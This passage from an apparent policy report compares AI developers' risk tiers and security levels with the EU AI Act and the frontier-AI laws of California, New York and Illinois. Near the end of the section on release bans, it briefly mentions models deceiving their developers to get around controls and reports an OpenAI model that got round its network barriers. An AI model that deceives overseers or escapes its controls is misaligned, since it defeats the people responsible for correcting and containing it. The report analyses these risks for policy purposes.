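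The security requirements are harder to compare. Anthropic listed the attackers it had to stop, including criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies. It excluded state hackers who target the company specifically, and about ten non-state groups with similar resources. OpenAI listed good practices, such as multi-factor authentication, outside audits and security staff on call around the clock. A company could adopt all of these and still not know whether a criminal gang could steal its weights. OpenAI's security may be as good as Anthropic's or better, but readers can't tell from the names of the levels.

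The High level is also a weak guide to the safeguards a model will get. OpenAI called its list of safeguards illustrative, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

ASL-3 is more specific, but it can still cover two products that work very differently. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include filter exemptions for trusted users. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter filters, so a customer can learn more from the product's name than from its safety level.

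### The same words with different meanings

Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, a model that still scored "high" with safeguards in place could not be released, but High now describes only what a model can do. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and treated it as High in biology, someone who remembered the old rule might have thought the company was breaking it.

Other companies use these words differently. Under its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta would not release a model rated "high" until safeguards reduced its risk to "moderate", much as in OpenAI's old scheme. Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds "critical capability levels", even the first one for a given danger, whereas OpenAI uses Critical only for its top tier.

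Software engineers already use low, medium, high and critical to rate how much damage a flaw could do. CNA's short report on GPT-6 Cyber mixes these ratings with OpenAI's rating of how well the model can attack. OpenAI rated the model "Critical", the model helped find 304 "critical" problems in Linux, and Mozilla classified 81 of the Firefox flaws it found as "high severity".

People also keep using old definitions after a policy changes. In August 2026, sixteen months after OpenAI removed its two lowest tiers, a Cloud Security Alliance note still described the framework as having four. The Alliance is an industry body that specialises in this kind of guidance, and both Anthropic and OpenAI mention its AI safety work in their frameworks. If the Alliance missed the change, most customers probably will too.

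News reports tend to drop the uncertainty a developer expresses about a level. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold for hacking. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* kept the "may", but eWeek's headline, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, left it out. OpenAI confirmed the rating two weeks later, so the headline proved right about Astra, but readers in August could have thought OpenAI had already confirmed it when the company was only taking a precaution.

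When OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" rating, it also explained in ordinary words that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". This explanation is longer than the label but much harder to misunderstand.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop, and describes roughly what resources those attackers would have.

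| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
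| SL5 | The most capable state hackers in their top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The SL scale lets an outsider compare companies that use different names for their levels. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended security roughly in line with SL2 for its first threshold on weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's ASL-3 was meant to stop organised criminals, the kind of attacker SL3 covers, so Anthropic set a harder target for a similar danger.

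ASL-3 and SL3 have matching numbers but cover different threats. SL3 covers insiders as well as criminal syndicates. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard also covers employees, except those who can get access to the systems that process the model weights and are therefore best placed to steal them.

RAND's scale has limits. RAND doesn't certify companies, so a developer that claims to have reached SL3 may have assessed itself. Nobody can fully test SL5, because that would take a thousand state hackers working for several years. The scale also leaves out harm that a model causes on its own initiative and misuse by customers, so a model with SL5 security could still answer a terrorist's questions.

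The scale also does not determine which level a model needs. For its most demanding thresholds, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but the exact standard depends on who might steal the weights. If a credible safety regime bound several developers, they would not have to guard against theft by one another, and the requirement might be lower.

### What drivers made of the levels of driving automation

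Cars have had a common scale for longer. The engineering association SAE International defines six levels of driving automation in a standard called J3016:

- **Level 0:** The driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
- **Level 1:** The car helps with either steering or speed.
- **Level 2:** The car controls both, but the driver must supervise it constantly.
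- **Level 3:** The car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when it asks.
- **Level 4:** The car drives itself in certain conditions and never needs the driver to take over in them.
- **Level 5:** The car can drive itself wherever a person could.

Regulators found SAE's levels of driving automation useful. In 2016 the US road safety agency adopted them in place of its own scale, and in 2021 it ordered companies to report certain crashes involving systems at Level 2 and above. The agency could refer to a definition that manufacturers already used.

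Drivers found automation harder to understand. For *What's in a name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, surveyed about 2,000 drivers. He gave them the names of five Level 2 systems without naming the manufacturers. For "Autopilot", 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 percent or less for each of the other names. In a 2018 survey by the American Automobile Association, 40 percent of people expected that systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT could drive the car by themselves.

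Advertisers added to the confusion. In 2016 Mercedes-Benz withdrew an American advertisement that introduced its new E-Class, a Level 2 car, by asking whether the world was ready for a car that can drive itself.

These surveys tested brand names, so they don't show that drivers misread SAE's numbers. Most drivers may never have seen the numbers. People probably also choose between ChatGPT and Claude without looking up a tier. An official scale can work well for engineers and regulators while the public gets its ideas from marketing.

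A car's level of driving automation describes how the car and the driver share the work. The manufacturer assigns the level based on the system's design, so a higher level doesn't mean that the car drives better. People could similarly misread ASL-3, which sounds safer than ASL-2 but means that the developer thinks the model may be more dangerous.

### Attempts to agree on common levels

OpenAI has a practical reason to want common levels. In November 2026 the company complained that it was making major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Without a way to compare labs' standards, OpenAI cannot reliably apply its clause on careless competitors, and Anthropic cannot reliably apply one of its promises to delay.

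Efforts so far have produced common formats and proposals, but no common levels. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a sample policy for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Any company may copy it and fill in the blanks. If many did, readers could find each topic under the same heading in every policy, but companies could still set different thresholds.

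In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. According to Business Today, the company wanted international standards to provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed minimum standards for safeguards. That would be a sensible place to start, since companies can name the levels after they agree on the evidence.

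OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), made the most specific proposal two months later. *Perplexity and Intelligence* argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Mint's *Explained* quotes him as proposing common limits based partly on these scores. OpenAI's own score, the logarithm of perplexity, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki did not propose a figure or a date for the first limit.

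Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, PYMNTS reports. One reason is that language models read text in pieces called tokens, and each company splits text differently. Suppose two models' errors on the same page each add up to 900. The first model splits the page into 1,000 tokens, so its average error is 0.9. The second splits it into 1,200, so its average is 0.75. If the limit were 0.8, only the second model would have crossed it, even though both predict the page equally well.

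Developers could solve this problem by measuring the error per character on an agreed text that none of them had used for training. A harder problem is that part of any text is unpredictable, so perplexity has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger jumps in ability. Evenly spaced limits would then allow larger and larger jumps in ability from one limit to the next.

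In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes someone at METR who doubts that it is exactly the right measure for slowing development but thinks it is much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent progress has come from more efficient methods.

Shared names could also do harm if companies adopted them before agreeing on the tests. Suppose every developer used the label "Level 3" for models that seriously help novices with weapons. One developer might have novices work with its model in a laboratory for weeks, while another gave its model a short written quiz. Both could report that their models were below Level 3, and a regulator might treat the two results as equivalent. Today's mismatched names are inconvenient, but they at least give readers a reason to check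 what each company means.

To avoid this, developers would need to agree on how to run each test and what counts as passing, as well as how to define the level. Agreeing on tests for biological weapons is difficult because a published test could help an attacker. An outside body could keep the test secret and run it on every company's models.

### What is left of the ASL vocabulary

Anthropic now uses ASLs only for its present safeguards, with ASL-3 as a minimum standard. The company promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, although the details may change.

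A customer can therefore still learn from the name roughly how Anthropic protects a particular model. The name would be a poor basis for a regulation because it refers to one company's current practices, which that company can revise. In its recommendations to the whole industry, Anthropic refers to RAND's scale instead.

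## Do laws use single thresholds or tiers?

Laws on the most advanced AI models mostly use a few numerical thresholds to determine which developers they cover, and leave developers to define the tiers of danger. California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds, one for computing power and one for revenue. The EU also has a computing power threshold, and it bans some uses of AI outright. None of these laws automatically bans the release of a model because of its capabilities. The legislatures of California and New York each passed a bill that would have banned some releases, but neither ban took effect.

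### What the EU bans and what it grades

The EU's AI Act sorts most AI systems by use. Article 5 bans certain practices, such as building facial recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet, or inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Systems for purposes such as hiring, marking exams or scoring credit are usually "high-risk", so their providers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Providers of chatbots only have to make sure users know they are talking to a machine. The Act imposes almost no duties on providers of most other software, such as spam filters.

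A system doesn't move up these categories by becoming more capable. A crude program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a far more capable one that drafts emails is not.

The banned practices are red lines in law, though some have exceptions. For example, police generally may not use live facial recognition in public places, but a member state can allow it for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child.

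Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) prohibits marketing such a system, putting it into service or using it. The rule on intimate images depends on consent, so it restricts what a system does rather than what it can draw. It is less clear how the rule applies to a general image generator that usually refuses such requests. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and will take comments until 8 January.

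Breaking the ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping "nudification" apps from spreading. It made these requests under a different law, the Digital Services Act, and approached the companies as distributors rather than developers of AI models.

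UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, reports that nine of the ten most popular sexualized deepfake websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators to enforce the AI Act, 15 months after the deadline. One day is too short to judge the ban, but even a clear prohibition needs enforcement.

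### Two classes of general-purpose model

A model like the one behind ChatGPT has too many uses for its provider to list in advance, so the AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Every provider of such a model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most must also keep technical documentation, although the Act exempts many open-source models from this. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

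Under the EU AI Act, the main test for systemic risk is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to establish, Article 51 presumes it for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users.

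A common way to estimate training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. A model with 500 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold but less than half of the 10²⁶ that the American states use.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, a power it has had since August 2026. This lets the EU, rather than the company, decide when to halt sales in Europe, but it would not stop a company from training its next model in Texas.

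### The EU code requires a tier above the current model

Providers can show that they meet their duties on systemic risk by following the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice, which came out in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Most leading Western developers signed that summer, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has the same duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

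Of these regimes, the code comes closest to requiring graduated safety levels. It names four risks that every signatory must cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. For each risk, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier above what the model has reached. It must also describe the safeguards needed at each tier and estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far.

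This partly restores Anthropic's promise to define the next level in advance, which the company had dropped four months earlier. It also means a company whose model reaches the top of its scale must add a higher level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no level above Critical, which Astra reached for hacking in September 2026, so the framework alone would no longer meet the requirement. OpenAI could define a higher level in the separate document it uses for its European duties.

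The code requires a company to explain how it uses tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and to leave a safety margin, so tiers alone do not decide whether the company may proceed. The margin must allow for tests that underestimate the model, abilities that people discover later, and safeguards that attackers get around. But the code doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so it doesn't settle the dispute over numerical limits.

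If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it must stop developing, selling and using the model until it has reduced the risk. This is a conditional pause, and the company is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Unlike the companies' own policies, the code is backed by a regulator that can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

### Three American states, one pair of thresholds

California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) set the pattern in the United States. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

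Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a frontier safety framework, summarise their risk assessments for the public, and regularly send the state an assessment of the risks from models they use internally.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. OpenAI took the figures in its Frontier Governance Framework from this kind of legal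 definition.

SB 53 lets companies choose between one threshold and several. A company's framework must describe the capability thresholds it uses, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". New York and Illinois copied this phrase. A company could therefore comply with a single threshold, and no state requires it to set a tier above its current model. Williams and Freund see the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, which may explain why the American laws give companies so much discretion.

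The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes nearly the same duties as California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which phases in over 2027 and 2028. Its main addition is a yearly audit of large developers by an outside firm with no financial interest in them beyond its fee. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in the country.

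An auditor in Illinois will see unredacted documents and report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which requires the company to follow its own framework. The audit doesn't establish whether the framework's thresholds are set at the right level. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that TechNet, an industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

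When a law requires a company to follow its own framework, the company's voluntary safety levels become enforceable. If the framework forbids releasing a model without certain safeguards, releasing it anyway breaks the law. But this requirement binds a company only to what its framework promises, and the company can change the framework. All three states require a company to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. They do not require advance notice, so a company could apparently loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and publish the change and its justification weeks later.

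The penalties are small. California's maximum is $1 million. New York and Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that only just qualifies as large earns about $1.4 million a day, more than the maximum fine for a first violation. The EU's 3 percent penalty equals about 11 days' revenue for any company large enough for the penalty to exceed the €15 million floor. In the cost model used earlier, where a year's pause cost $4 billion, a $1 million fine would not noticeably affect the decision to stop.

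### The release bans that did not take effect

California's SB 1047 would have gone further in 2024. *SB 1047*, a California State Assembly committee analysis, says the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Developers would have needed the ability to shut such a model down completely, and could not have released it if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits, which Illinois revived two years later.

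Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that it might give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold but mainly requires disclosure. His objection to compute also applies to SB 53, but it matters less there because a badly placed threshold affects which developers must make disclosures rather than which models are banned.

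New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model if they determined that it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The amended law has no such clause. It forbids large developers to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, as Illinois will from January. But the statement contains only contact details and ownership information, so a developer can file one regardless of how dangerous its model is.

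Neither ban was a strict red line of the kind campaigners want. Both depended on the risk of harm rather than on capability itself, so a developer could in principle have made a forbidden release lawful by adding safeguards. The word "unreasonable" is also as vague as OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize".

The state laws contain one trigger that resembles a red line. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even if nobody gets hurt. California allows 15 days for the report. The IDAIS scientists, by contrast, would forbid systems that consistently deceive their designers.

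Most escapes would not automatically count as critical safety incidents, because the law covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The OpenAI model that got round its network barriers in September would therefore be reportable only if its behaviour met the test for deception and higher risk.

### What triggers each duty?

| Duty | Where it applies | Kind of trigger | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
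| Do not market or use the system | EU | Use or behaviour | A practice listed in Article 5 |
| Risk management, records and human oversight | EU | Use | A high-risk purpose such as hiring |
| Copyright policy and training data summary | EU | Generality | A model that can do many different tasks |
| Testing, risk reduction and security | EU | Capability, presumed from compute | 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision |
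| Safeguards for each risk tier | EU code | Capability | Tiers that the developer defines |
| Release report and incident reporting | California, New York, Illinois | Compute | 10²⁶ operations |
| Published framework and risk summaries | The same three states | Compute and company size | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Disclosure statement | New York, Illinois | Compute and company size | The same |
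| Yearly outside audit | Illinois | Compute and company size | The same |
| No release at unreasonable risk | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Compute, spending and risk | 10²⁶ operations, $100 million and a risk of critical harm |

Not every American AI law starts from compute. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) explains that Colorado's AI Act, as signed in 2024, imposes duties on systems that help make important decisions about people's jobs, housing or credit. This approach is much closer to the EU's high-risk category than to California's thresholds.

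### Why legislators count operations and dollars

SB 53 is unusually explicit about what makes a good legal threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the department must consider whether a company can know before it trains a model if the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer.

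Compute does well on all three. A developer plans a training run in advance, and an outsider who knows how many chips the run used can check the total compute. For instance, 30,000 chips that each average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second perform about 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Capability does badly. If Anthropic's own staff cannot always tell whether a model has passed a capability threshold, a court would find it even harder.

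Revenue is easier to establish than either, since companies already have to account for it. California's legislators wanted the law to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the $500 million revenue threshold exempts almost every start-up from the heavier duties. An earlier draft of SB 53 defined large developers by compute alone, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

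Using the same figures across states also saves money, because a developer that has worked out its status in California knows its status in New York and Illinois. The 10²⁶ figure is older than any of the state laws. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that it was the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

So these laws combine a rule with a standard, in Kaplow's terms. They use numerical thresholds to determine which companies are covered, but they require judgment about whether a company's safeguards are good enough. The American laws leave that judgment mostly to the company.

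### What compute misses

The computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, training methods become three times as efficient. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. In the third year, the requirement would fall below even the EU's threshold. The danger would be the same or greater, because many more companies could afford to build such a model.

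The California legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need more legislation. The yearly review could recommend a lower threshold, but that would also cover many harmless models, because compute doesn't indicate whether a model is good at virology or translation.

Some models fall below the threshold for other reasons. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation, and get much of the large model's ability with far less compute. New York's original bill covered some distilled models, but the amended definition doesn't mention them. A model trained only on genetic sequences could be useful for designing a pathogen, but it may not count as a foundation model under the state laws, because their definitions require broad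 training data and general output. Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The laws also count only the operations used to build and modify a model. Many recent models do better on hard problems when they run longer on each answer, but the laws don't count the computing power this uses.

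Under a revenue threshold, a start-up with $5 billion from investors and no revenue yet could train the most capable model in the world without counting as a *large* frontier developer. It would not need a framework or, in Illinois, an audit. The original RAISE Act would have covered this start-up because it set a threshold of $100 million in training spending (National Law Review, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, 2025). The amendment replaced that test with one based on revenue (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). This made the law more consistent with California's, but it left out start-ups of this kind, which might be the most tempted to take risks.

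A single threshold also applies the same rules to every model above it. The states place the same duties on a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations as on one trained with a hundred times as many. Any increase in safeguards between the two has to come from the developer's own graduated safety levels.

The EU's presumption is a better design than the American cut-off, because officials can exempt models above the threshold and add models below it. It gives companies less certainty, and it depends on a regulator with enough expertise to know when compute is misleading. These drawbacks seem acceptable for duties that consist mostly of testing and reporting. If crossing the threshold meant a ban, companies and courts would want much better evidence than a count of operations.

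### Anthropic's "regulatory ladder"

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and set a goal of publishing a policy roadmap with concrete proposals for a "regulatory ladder". It described the ladder as policies that scale with increasing risk and could guide governments. Anthropic didn't specify the tiers in the announcement.

A law could use compute to determine which developers must test their models, since compute can be estimated in advance, and capability to determine what happens next. Any developer planning a run above 10²⁶ operations would have to test the model and report the results. If the tests could not rule out serious help with known weapons, an outside auditor would have to approve the safeguards before release. If the model might be able to automate AI research, a regulator would have to approve further training.

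A regulator that had to prove danger before moving a company up a tier would face the same ambiguous tests as Anthropic. Tiers would work better if the burden of proof were on the developer, as IDAIS proposes for its red lines. TechNet's complaint about subjective audits suggests that industry groups would object to this.

Williams and Freund call for Anthropic to campaign harder for regulation, though they do not discuss legal tiers directly. They write that the company's efforts seem to fall short of what its own reasoning implies, but grant that the political climate is difficult. Anthropic did support Illinois's audit requirement, which California and New York lack.

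Little federal groundwork existed when Anthropic announced the goal, and the company complained that safety discussions had yet to gain traction at that level. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a government review of new frontier models, which Latham & Watkins describes as voluntary. Illinois will let developers follow a federal regime instead of its own law if the state finds the federal requirements at least equivalent, including independent audits, so a voluntary review would not qualify.
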